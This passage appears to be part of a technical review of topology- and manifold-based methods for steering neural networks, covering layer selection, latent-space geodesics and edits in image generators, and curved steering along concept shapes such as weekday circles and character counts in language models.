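*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026; not the Nguyen of Topological Steering) keeps the ordinary mean-difference vector and uses topology to decide which layer to add it to. The layer matters a great deal, and in Llama 3 8B steering at some layers gave worse results than no steering. The paper uses six sets of yes-or-no questions about traits such as conscientiousness. Each training pair consists of the same question followed once by the answer that fits the trait and once by the answer that doesn't.

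At every layer, they put the coordinates on a common scale and subtract the second activation in each pair from the first. This gives a cloud of about 700 differences. The layer's score is the total persistence of this cloud, computed as the length of its minimum spanning tree. They then steer at the one, two or three layers with the highest scores.

If the five points from the earlier example were the differences, their average would be (3, 1.6) and the score would be 16. Adding (10, 0) to each point would change the average to (13, 1.6) but leave the score at 16. The score therefore measures how far the pairs' differences spread around their average, and the average affects it only indirectly, through the rescaling of coordinates.

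The steering vector treats all the pairs alike, so it isn't obvious why a wide spread should mark a good layer. Nguyen and colleagues prove that more spread raises their score and lowers a standard measure of class separation, so the two can rank layers in opposite orders. The proof does not show which order is better for steering, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

TopoSteer's main competitor is LayerNavigator, a 2025 method that combines class separation with how consistently the differences point the same way. Nguyen and colleagues report that a variant of TopoSteer that first rescales every difference to length 1 outperformed LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in four. TopoSteer's main score, which skips the rescaling, won seven, tied one and lost seven. Taking the better of the two variants in each comparison gives the same count as the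 rescaled variant alone.

The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer that fits the trait. Each figure for a steered model averages the results from steering at one, two and three layers.

| Model | No steering | Random middle layers | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer, main score | TopoSteer, length-1 variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 73.1 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 77.2 |
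| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 83.2 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 83.5 |

In four of the models, both variants of TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator by at most 1.5 points. The large gain is in Qwen 3B and comes entirely from the length-1 variant, which ranked the last of the model's 36 layers highest on all six tasks. LayerNavigator chose layers in the middle or somewhat later, and the random baseline drew only from the middle third, so neither tried the last few layers. When steering at one layer, always choosing the last would have given the same result as the length-1 variant on this model, without any topology.

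Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer, their main score, with a method that chooses where to steer by testing each layer on labelled prompts. The trial-based method averaged 81.3%, against 78.9% for TopoSteer, but took about twice as long. The length-1 variant of TopoSteer had a slightly higher average, 81.5%, but only because of its result on Qwen 3B. The trial-based method beat it on the other four models. The researchers also searched through many other topological scores. The best score for each model and task matched or beat LayerNavigator in 29 of 30 cases, but they picked these scores after seeing the test results, and no single score was best in every case.

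### Editing the shape itself

Topological Steering and TopoSteer both use topology to make a selection: one selects examples and the other selects a layer. Both then apply ordinary steering by adding a vector, which leaves the cloud's topology unchanged. *AdaBet* (2025) similarly uses Betti numbers to choose which layers of a network to train.

Beshkov's condition suggests that a continuous edit can change the topology of a set of activations only if it sends different activations to the same point. Ablation along a direction does this. For example, ablating a circle of activations (cos u, sin u) along d = (1, 0) sends every point to (0, sin u), so the circle collapses into a line segment and its loop disappears.

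Nguyen and colleagues did something similar with real activations. In a 32-layer model, the differences formed two lobes at every layer, linked by the longest edge of the spanning tree. Each lobe contained 350 pairs. The split reflected whether the answer that fitted the trait was "yes" or "no", an artifact of how the questions were written. Removing one direction merged the lobes. They removed it only to study their score, and did not steer with it.

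An ordinary edit along a direction at inference can therefore change the topology of a cloud of activations. Showing that the topology itself affects the output is much harder. If the ablation removes only 99% of the component along d, the circle becomes a thin ellipse, (0.01 cos u, sin u), which still has a loop. But every activation is within 0.01 of where full ablation would have put it, so the outputs will be almost the same with or without the loop, unless the later layers are extremely sensitive to small changes there.

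This happens because the network processes each prompt in a separate run. The clouds in these studies combine activations from hundreds of runs, and no layer receives the whole cloud. During training, however, the weights adjust to the whole data set, and a loss can act on its shape. At inference, a topological description can still help researchers notice structure, as it did with the two lobes. But to steer along a loop, they also need coordinates on it, which Betti numbers don't provide.

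## Image generators: curved paths were available early and straight ones were used

Image generators provide coordinates, which Betti numbers do not. A generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The images it can produce form a curved surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and the code gives a position on that surface. To edit an image, a researcher changes its code and runs the generator again, so any path through the space of codes, straight or curved, gives a series of edits. Researchers could use manifold methods to intervene from the start, but the best-known editing tools moved codes in straight lines.

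### Measuring distance between images

Equal steps in the code can change the image by very different amounts. To correct for this, researchers use the generator's Jacobian J(z), which lists how fast each pixel changes with each number in the code z. A small step dz changes the image by about J dz, and the squared length of that change is dzᵀG dz, where

G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z).

G is called the pullback metric because it carries distances between images back to the codes. Adding up the lengths of many small steps gives the length of a path. A geodesic is a path that no small detour can shorten, and the shortest path between two images is always a geodesic. This path stays on the surface of images that the generator can produce, whereas a direct fade between the two images would usually leave it.

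In a simple example, a generator's code is a radius r and an angle u, and its "image" has two pixels, (r cos u, r sin u). With u in radians, a small step in the code moves the image a squared distance of dr² + r²du², so the same change in angle changes the image more when r is larger. The straight path through the codes from r = 1, u = 0° to r = 1, u = 90° keeps r at 1, and the image follows a quarter circle of length 1.57. The shortest path between the two images, (1, 0) and (0, 1), has length 1.41. To follow it, the code has to curve, with r falling to 0.71 at 45° and then rising back to 1.

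### Two studies of geodesics in 2017

In *Latent Space Oddity*, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) computed such paths for variational autoencoders (VAEs), which train a generator together with an encoder that maps images back to codes. Their generators gave each pixel an average value and an uncertainty, so their metric included a term for changes in the uncertainty. Because ordinary VAEs estimate uncertainty badly where there is no training data, Arvanitidis et al. replaced the part of the network that estimates it with one whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. With this change, shortest paths rarely leave the region around the data.

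Clustering the codes of small VAEs trained on handwritten digits worked better with geodesic distance than with straight-line distance. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, the F-measure, which scores how well clusters match the true labels, rose from 77.6% to 94.3%. It rose from 77.8% to 89.5% for 3, 4 and 7, and from 64.9% to 81.1% for 5, 6 and 9. The image also changed more smoothly along the geodesic from a 0 to a 1 than along the straight path, where it switched abruptly.

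Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, found much smaller differences. They represented a path as a chain of codes with fixed ends and used gradient descent to move the codes in between, minimising the sum of squared differences between the images generated from neighbouring codes. On a VAE trained on points from a saddle-shaped surface, the geodesic was about 35% shorter than the path that a straight line through the codes produced.

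They then trained VAEs with 32-number codes on about 162,000 celebrity faces and 530,000 digits from photographs of house numbers. The geodesics were again shorter than the straight paths, but the difference was less pronounced than on the saddle. Shao and colleagues give lengths for a few pairs of images but no average. They also measured how well distances grouped images with the same label, using a score that is higher when less of the total squared distance lies within groups. On faces, geodesic distance scored 0.778 and straight-line distance scored 0.764. On digits, geodesic distance scored 0.9025 and straight-line distance scored 0.9021.

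Shao and colleagues conclude that the surfaces have "surprisingly little curvature" and that straight lines are therefore close to geodesics. The second claim does not follow from the first alone. In the two-pixel example, the images fill a flat plane, so there is no curvature, but the straight path was still 11% longer than the shortest one. The direct comparisons of lengths and distances are better evidence, though they cover one type of network and two datasets, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge.

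The two studies also used different metrics. Shao and colleagues left out the uncertainty term, so their geodesics were less likely to avoid regions without data. Neither study tested both metrics on the same generator, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

In 2017, Shao and colleagues also made a curved edit for a named attribute. They averaged faces with closed mouths and faces with open mouths, then computed the geodesic from one average to the other. They carried its starting direction along the surface to a new face and followed a geodesic from there. Adding the difference between the two average codes to the new face's code gave a visually similar image.

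### Finding a direction for age or pose

Researchers had noticed by 2016 that adding and subtracting codes could produce meaningful changes in the images of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that tries to spot its fakes. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, turned this into a systematic method called InterFaceGAN:

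1. Train a classifier to score faces for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses.
2. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes and score them.
3. For each attribute, take the codes of the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scorers, and use 70% of them to fit a flat boundary between the two groups.
4. Take the vector n of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary, and edit any face by z′ = z + αn.

In PGGAN, one of the two generators studied, the boundaries classified at least 95.6% of the held-out clear cases correctly. On the other 480,000 faces, accuracy was 90.3% for pose and 75.3% for age. The pose vector came from a left-or-right label, but moving along it turned the head continuously.

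Editing one attribute sometimes changed others. The age and gender vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.49, and making a face older also tended to make it male. Shen and colleagues removed the age vector's component along the gender vector, which is the same operation as ablation along a direction. The edited faces then aged without changing gender.

*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, measured these side effects. In PGGAN, the uncorrected age edit raised the age score by 0.50 and the "male" score by 0.35. StyleGAN, the other generator, first converts each random code into an intermediate code that it feeds to all its layers. Editing the intermediate code raised the age score by 0.54 and the "male" score by only 0.03, but raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20. The table shows how much each edit changed the person's identity according to a face-recognition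 model, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1.

| Edit | PGGAN | StyleGAN, random code | StyleGAN, intermediate code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

Editing the intermediate code preserved identity best, except when the edit changed pose. The subtraction trick did not help there. Moving along the age vector added glasses, but that vector was almost perpendicular to the eyeglasses vector, so there was almost nothing to subtract.

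Large edits also failed. When a code moved more than about five units from the boundary, farther than almost any random code lies, the face no longer looked like the same person. Shen and colleagues attributed this to the linear assumption and suggested that nonlinear edits would solve it.

InterFaceGAN needs a classifier for every attribute. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found directions first and named them afterwards. For StyleGAN, they computed a million intermediate codes and their principal components, which took about two minutes on a desktop computer. A user then moved a slider for each component and named it after what changed. One component mixed head rotation with gender, but applying it only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation.

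Härkönen and colleagues used random directions as a control. Holding the first eight components fixed and randomising the other 504 kept a cat's pose roughly constant while its appearance changed. Holding eight random directions fixed instead let almost everything change. This comparison is evidence for the components as a set, but the researchers judged individual edits by eye and did not measure how well each edit preserved other attributes.

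Some edits carried over associations from the training photos. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The wrinkle edit aged adults but hardly affected children. Most of the first ten or so components worked only within two standard deviations of the starting image. Beyond that, the pictures became unrealistic.

### Where one vector was not enough

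If editing an attribute requires different changes in different parts of the space, no single vector will work for every image. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues tested this in *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing* (2021), using StyleGAN2 generators trained on computer-made scenes whose attributes were all known. One dataset showed a robot arm holding objects, and the other was a more realistic version with more attributes.

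They trained a small network that takes the current code and returns the direction of the next step, so the path can curve. Training rewarded paths that changed the chosen attribute and left the others alone. For comparison, they trained a single constant direction with the same goal and the same path length. The curved edits balanced these two aims reasonably well for every attribute, while the straight ones either failed on some starting images or disturbed other attributes more. Because the straight version had the same training, a badly chosen vector probably doesn't explain its failure.

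Khrulkov and colleagues suspect that researchers kept using straight edits because most of them worked on faces, where straight edits are good enough. Earlier papers had mentioned nonlinear edits but had not shown that they were needed.

### Controlling quality through regions

Linear regions also had a practical use in generators. *Polarity Sampling* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) treated a generator as a piecewise affine function. On each region, the generator scales volume by a constant factor, the product of its Jacobian's singular values, which equals the square root of the determinant of G. Where this factor is large, the generator spreads its images thinly over the surface. The method draws codes with an extra weight equal to the factor raised to a power ρ.

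If two regions are equally likely under ordinary sampling and have factors of 1 and 4, each supplies half the images when ρ = 0. When ρ = −1, their weights are 1 and ¼, so 80% of the images come from the first region, where images are dense. When ρ = 1, 80% come from the second. The review *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) explains that negative values of ρ favour typical, high-quality images and positive values favour diverse ones.

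The method set new records on the FID score, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better). Humayun and colleagues report 2.57 for StyleGAN2 on faces and 2.27 on cars. The generator needs no retraining, but *Diverse Rare Sample Generation with Pretrained GANs* (2024) notes that a user must first generate many samples and compute their Jacobians.

Polarity Sampling is a working control based on regions, and unlike the network repairs of 2021, it does not require the user to specify outputs. But it selects which images to generate and does not edit a given one. The stretching factor also does not indicate what an image shows, so users cannot use it to request an older face or a turned head. InterFaceGAN also had a direction for image quality, which could be used to repair a particular face. Shen and colleagues found it by labelling 4,000 flawed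 images by hand.

### Why straight edits prevailed

Straight paths were used partly because they require less computation. A geodesic requires a new optimisation or the solution of differential equations for every pair of images, while an edit along a direction requires one addition. But finding the directions could take considerable work, since InterFaceGAN needed half a million scored images. Khrulkov and colleagues trained each curved edit in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, which probably would not have deterred a laboratory that could train a GAN. The 2017 papers give no running times for their geodesics, so the size of the saving is unknown.

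Near-flatness would explain why people who used straight lines on faces noticed little loss, but not why one vector should make every face older. Even on a flat surface, ageing could require a different direction for each face, so the failures that Khrulkov and colleagues found do not prove that their surfaces were curved. The evidence for flatness comes from VAEs, whereas the popular directions were in GANs. Near-flatness may not hold in diffusion models, a later kind of generator, where *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) describes abrupt transitions between types of image.

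Another weakness of geodesics was that the usual metric measures differences between pixels. Shifting a face slightly to one side changes many pixels but little that a viewer cares about. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) argues that such a metric is a poor guide to meaning, and that using an ordinary classifier to measure distance instead introduces the classifier's vulnerability to adversarial changes.

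Judging by the record, ease of labelling best explains why straight paths were used. Shen and colleagues knew the geometric work and cited both 2017 papers, but they complained that research on smooth interpolation had proceeded regardless of whether anyone could control the meaning of the image. Once a direction has been named, it works as a slider on any image, at least approximately, whereas a geodesic connects only one pair of images. Names also mattered more than straight lines through the codes in a later choice of method. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) rejects GANSpace because many of its directions mix concepts, and uses named sliders that adjust a diffusion model's weights.

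This explanation is incomplete, because Shao and colleagues had already shown how to carry a labelled change along a surface. Researchers may have ignored that method because it was more complicated, its results looked the same as those of vector addition, or vector arithmetic was already familiar. None of the later face-editing papers compared it with their directions. Meanwhile, *Beyond Local Linearity* (2026) calls the pullback metric a standard tool for studying generators, and *Curveball Steering* (2026) adapts it to steer language models.

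## The circle of weekdays: from a described curve to steering along it

Straight edits prevailed in image generators largely because researchers could name a direction and apply it to any image. The days of the week have names and a known order, so they are a good test of whether researchers can edit along a curve as deliberately as along a direction. In 2024, researchers described a circle of weekdays in language models and intervened on it in the same paper. In 2026, others steered models step by step along a fitted curve.

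### Finding the circle and patching it

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) begins by defining what makes a feature truly multi-dimensional. A two-dimensional feature qualifies only if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into two parts that are never active together. A circle qualifies because knowing one coordinate of a point narrows down the other.

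Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is penalised for using many directions at once, so it is likely to cover a circle with many similar directions, each for a small part of it. They therefore grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2 small, three groups showed circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century, arranged in order. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a measure of how hard a feature is to split. Mistral 7B, a larger model, also had circles for days and months.

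To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as it would by guessing. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do this task, so having the circles does not show that a model can calculate with them.

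The intervention changed the starting day in Mistral and Llama:

1. Reduce the activations at the starting day's token to their five leading principal components.
2. Fit a linear probe with two outputs that sends day number k to the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).
3. Choose a different day and find the change in activation that moves the probe's reading to that day's point.
4. Add this change to the average activation over all prompts, and let the model finish its answer.

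Starting from the average removes everything else that distinguished the original day, so backup copies of that day can't interfere. In the early layers, this edit changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt containing the other day. It usually worked better than copying all five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

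Engels and colleagues also tried points that no day occupies, at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. The results for Mistral suggest that the angle encodes the day. In another test, they replaced the fitted plane with the one the SAE had found. At layer 8, this reduced the average lead of the new answer over the old one from 2.58 to 2.01 logits. But when they applied the layer 8 planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

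This experiment tested a circle causally, but it did so by patching a two-dimensional linear subspace. Engels and colleagues accept that their features are linear in this broader sense. The circular description determined which points in the plane to try, and ordinary tools were enough to move the activation to them.

The patch also doesn't show how the model does the addition. If it rotated around the circle, four months after November should be as easy as four months after January. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama 3.1 8B answered every month question correctly when the answer fell in the same year, and only 55% when it ran into the next. Some of the questions in the second group added more than twelve months, but the published figures imply an accuracy of only about 67% on the rest. The paper concludes that the model uses base-10 addition and has trouble bringing a large sum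 back into the cycle. The circle can therefore represent the starting month even if the model does the calculation elsewhere.

### A curve that counts characters

Another curve appears in a task that language models learn from ordinary text. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and a model has to predict the breaks from tokens, without seeing the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

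Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each number of characters since the last line break, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. A linear probe could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction. To store 150 counts that way, the model would have to space them so closely that neighbours blur together or else use very large activations. A curve that bends through several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart without making the activations much larger.

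The bends also help in calculating the space left on the line. An attention head compares activations after applying linear maps to them. One head rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head therefore responds when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate.

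The researchers tested the curve in two ways. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. They used a random subspace of the same size as a control. They also changed the count that the model perceived at the end of a passage where the next word, "aluminum", no longer fitted on the line. To replace the true count of 42 with a count c, they used

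a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ_c is the average activation for count c. Making this change within the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

Each of these edits adds a mean-difference vector. The curve provides a different vector for every pair of counts, whereas a single direction would provide only multiples of the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues describe the subspace as "perfect for causal intervention" and value the curve for explaining how the model builds and transforms the count. On this account, the curve's main advantage over linear tools was explanation rather than control. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is straightforward only for known continuous variables.

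### Two paths from Tuesday to Friday

Wurgaft and colleagues asked what happens between the points. In Llama 3.1 8B, they edited the activation at the last token at layer 28, where the model's answer is nearly determined. Besides weekdays, they used questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The curve for each task is a cubic spline that runs exactly through the centroids, which are the average activations for each possible answer. It forms a closed loop for days and months and an open curve for letters and ages.

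Let h₀ and h₁ be the centroids for the starting and target answers, and let t run from 0 to 1. The straight path is

(1 − t)h₀ + th₁.

For the curved path, let s be the function that turns a position on the spline into an activation, and let u₀ and u₁ be the positions of the two centroids. The path is

s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁).

Both formulas mix the start and the target in the same proportions, but the first mixes their activations and the second mixes their positions on the curve. At 50 points along each path, the researchers edited the activation in 16 randomly chosen prompts and averaged the resulting probabilities.

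Steering from Tuesday to Friday along the curved path moves probability smoothly to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. Along the straight path, probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of the researchers work, also reports that the most likely tokens partway along the straight path are not days of the week.

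To measure this, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another curve, through the average output probabilities for each answer without intervention. The distance between an output p and a point q on this curve is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ). It is zero for identical outputs, and 0.35 between an even split over two days and certainty about one of them. For each path, they added up the distances from its outputs to the nearest points on the curve. The straight path's total was between 2.6 and 3.0 times the curved path's, with an average of 2.8.

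| Task | Distance from natural outputs, curved path | Distance from natural outputs, straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The method also worked on surfaces. When a prompt consisted of a long random walk over words placed on a 5 × 5 grid, the model's activations formed a bent sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted row but kept the column, and moving along the other changed the column but kept the row. In a small network trained to predict video frames of a car in a valley, steering along the curved path moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along the straight path produced blurred cars and then a jump to the end position.

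### Why the straight path leaves the natural range

Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. Tuesday and Friday are 3 × 360/7, or about 154 degrees, apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is cos(77°), or about 0.22, from the centre, while every natural activation is at distance 1. The midpoint is at 0.62 for days that are two apart and at 0.90 for neighbours. A straight path therefore stays close to the circle when the step is short, but passes near the centre when it is long.

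But passing near the centre doesn't fully explain the jumps. On a flat circle, the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday still lies in the direction halfway between Wednesday and Thursday. If the later layers scored each day by how far the activation extends towards that day's centroid, the highest-scoring day along the straight path would still change from Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday to Friday. Wednesday or Thursday would score highest over the middle 29% of the straight path, compared with 67% of the curve.

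One likely reason for the jumps is that the centroids also differ outside the plane of the circle. Suppose each day has an additional component of length b along its own direction. The midpoint of the straight path contains half of Tuesday's component and half of Friday's, but none of Wednesday's or Thursday's. Under the same scoring rule, Tuesday and Friday outscore the days between them if b is greater than 0.55. The fitted curve avoids this because it passes through the actual centroids for Wednesday and Thursday, including their components outside the plane.

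### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of natural outputs and used gradient-based optimisation to find activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line and did not use the fitted activation curve. If only the endpoints mattered, the search could have found many other routes.

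The paths it found bent towards the activation curve. The researchers measured the match with an R² that equals 1 when every point on a path lies exactly on the curve. For weekdays, R² was 0.77 for the path it found and 0.42 for the straight line. The figures were 0.75 and 0.32 for months, 0.78 and 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 and 0.24 for ages. In the car network, the path it found was almost as close to the curve as the curved steering path.

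The reverse search is better evidence for the curve than the forward test. In the forward test, the activation curve passes through the centroids for Wednesday and Thursday, which are averages of activations that naturally lead to those answers, so natural outputs there are unsurprising. The reverse search did not have this advantage. In the tasks other than weekdays, it did include a small penalty for activations whose length differed from that of the endpoints, which may have discouraged a shortcut through the middle. The weekday search had no penalty and still gave one of the best matches.

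Fitting the curve to natural activations also partly answers Sutter and colleagues' worry about flexible maps. The fit doesn't use the effects of interventions, so the spline can't learn to produce the desired answers by itself.

### What the comparison leaves open

Both paths run between the same two centroids, so the advantage of the curve is in the intermediate states. Someone who only wants the answer "Friday" can steer the model straight to Friday's centroid. An output can also resemble the model's ordinary outputs without being the one a user wants. In these tasks the wanted output is a single word that a user could request in the prompt, and prompting beat every steering method in AxBench.

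The experiment compares the curve with one long straight line. A chain of short straight steps, from Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday to Friday, would pass through the same centroids as the curve and stay at least 0.90 of the radius away from the centre of the ideal circle. Building this chain requires knowing the order of the days but not fitting a spline, and it might bring most of the curve's benefit.

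The two edits also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. The straight path replaced all 4,096 numbers, while the curved path replaced only the 64 leading principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Keeping more of the original could explain some of the difference in naturalness.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, applied the 64-component edit to both routes in an instruction-tuned version of the same model. The difference between the routes nearly vanished. For weekdays, the distance from natural outputs was 0.1011 on the curve and 0.1014 on the straight line. The straight line did slightly better on months and ages, and the curve did slightly better on letters. These totals are on a different scale from Wurgaft and colleagues'. But neither weekday path moved the model much. Even at the end of the path, the target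 day had a probability of only 5% and was the model's top answer for 29% of the pairs. Two routes that hardly steer the model will look alike, so the tie is weak evidence against the curve. It is unclear why the same kind of edit had a strong effect in one study and a weak one in the other.

### When the intermediate state is the goal

For some tasks, researchers want the state in the middle. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched the distribution. The average activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700 and a standard deviation of 100 formed a curve.

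Suppose a researcher wants to move the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500 and keep the spread at 100. The usual method adds half of the vector from the average activation for 300 to the average activation for 700. This moved the mean towards 500 but also made the predicted spread much larger. Following a spline through the averages moved the mean while keeping the spread close to 100. In practice, the unwanted change in spread from the straight edit matters more than an odd-looking path.

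The study also shows why a single direction fails here even though the mean is easy to read. Linear probes distinguished the means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate means of 300 and 350 worked only on nearby means and got worse further along the curve. Steering along the difference between two probes' weights also inflated the spread. Blending the probes smoothly along the curve avoided this, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

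Another result complicates the idea of a natural path. When the numbers in the list suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread of its predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. Without intervention, then, the model moves between these two states through a period of high uncertainty. A broad prediction halfway between them is unnatural after a steady list with a mean of 500, but natural when the evidence has just changed. Whether steering stays in the natural range therefore depends on which natural activations the researcher uses for comparison.

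### Curves for concepts without a known order

Fitting a spline requires labeled examples and an order for them. Wurgaft and colleagues name this as a limitation and note that traits such as flattery or a tendency to refuse may not have such a simple shape. Two other methods relax this requirement.

*Curveball Steering* needs only examples with and without a behaviour. It uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main axes of variation after a polynomial transformation has added products of the original coordinates. The method averages each group in these new coordinates, shifts an activation by a multiple of the difference between the averages, and converts the result back. This conversion is approximate, so the method also adds back the part of the original activation that the new coordinates miss. Because the new coordinates are curved, a fixed step in them changes each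 activation by a different amount and in a different direction.

The table compares this with ordinary mean-difference steering in two small models. For the four behaviours, the figures are percentage-point increases in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a two-way question. For the four traits, they are increases in a language model's rating out of 100.

| Target | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
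|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

The curved method won seven of the eight comparisons on two-way questions. On open-ended writing it won three, tied one and lost four, some by a wide margin. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on the task and the model. The straight edits on Phi never gained more than three points on the two-way questions, so a better-chosen vector or layer might have narrowed the gap.

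The paper's analysis suggests a simpler explanation than smooth curvature. When the researchers clustered the examples that lacked the behaviour and computed a steering vector for each cluster, these vectors differed substantially from the overall one. Choosing among a few vectors according to where the activation lies might capture much of the same benefit.

Oozeer and colleagues keep the weekday tasks but don't label the prompts or specify that Monday follows Sunday. They still need a list of the possible answers, such as the seven weekday names. They train an encoder on pairs of prompts so that the distance between two encoded activations matches the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two prompts. The encoder then defines distances in activation space, and they steer along the shortest path, as earlier researchers had done in image generators.

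| Task | Distance from natural outputs, learned path | Distance, better of spline and straight line | Final probability of target, learned path | Final probability, spline or straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.009 | 0.101 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Months | 0.046 | 0.112 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Letters | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Ages | 0.531 | 0.188 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

The learned path put more probability on the target in all four tasks, but its outputs were more natural only for weekdays and months, which have few possible answers. Oozeer and colleagues also point out that the comparison is uneven, because their method replaces all 4,096 numbers in the activation and the two baselines replace only 64 components. When they trained encoders on those 64 components, none of the encoders steered the model. The larger edit may therefore account for much of the gain. Running the straight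 line and the spline on the full activation would test this, and they list that experiment as a next step.

### Covering a curve with several SAE features

If a concept lies on a curve, no single SAE feature can represent all of it, but a group of features might. Gurnee and colleagues found ten such features for character counts. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and at most positions two are active. Together they closely reproduce the average activations for all 150 counts, with slight kinks in the curve near the features.

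*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can cover a curve or surface. In shattering, different parts of the shape use almost entirely separate features. In compact capture, a small set of features spans the space that contains the shape, and their coefficients serve as coordinates. In dilution, the features overlap from one part to the next, but no small set covers the whole shape. On artificial data made from known shapes, the outcome depended on how many features the SAE could use at once, and compact capture appeared only when that number was intermediate.

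Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post about this work, reports that SAEs trained on real models show dilution. One feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat, and each label is accurate for its own end of the temperature curve, but someone reading the features one at a time would miss that both represent temperature. The researchers could still recover the shapes by clustering features that tend to be active together, which revealed curved structures in Llama 3.1 8B without any labels.

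Steering with such a group is harder than reading it. Suppose an SAE has one feature for each weekday, pointing to that day's place on a circle of radius 1. Tuesday has a coefficient of 1 on its own feature and 0 on the others. An ordinary SAE edit would raise the Wednesday coefficient to 1 and leave Tuesday's unchanged, which moves the activation off the circle, to a distance of 1.80 from the centre. Reaching the point on the circle halfway between the two days means setting both coefficients to 0.55. A few directions can cover the circle, but moving around it requires a rule for changing their coefficients together, which the dictionary doesn't provide.

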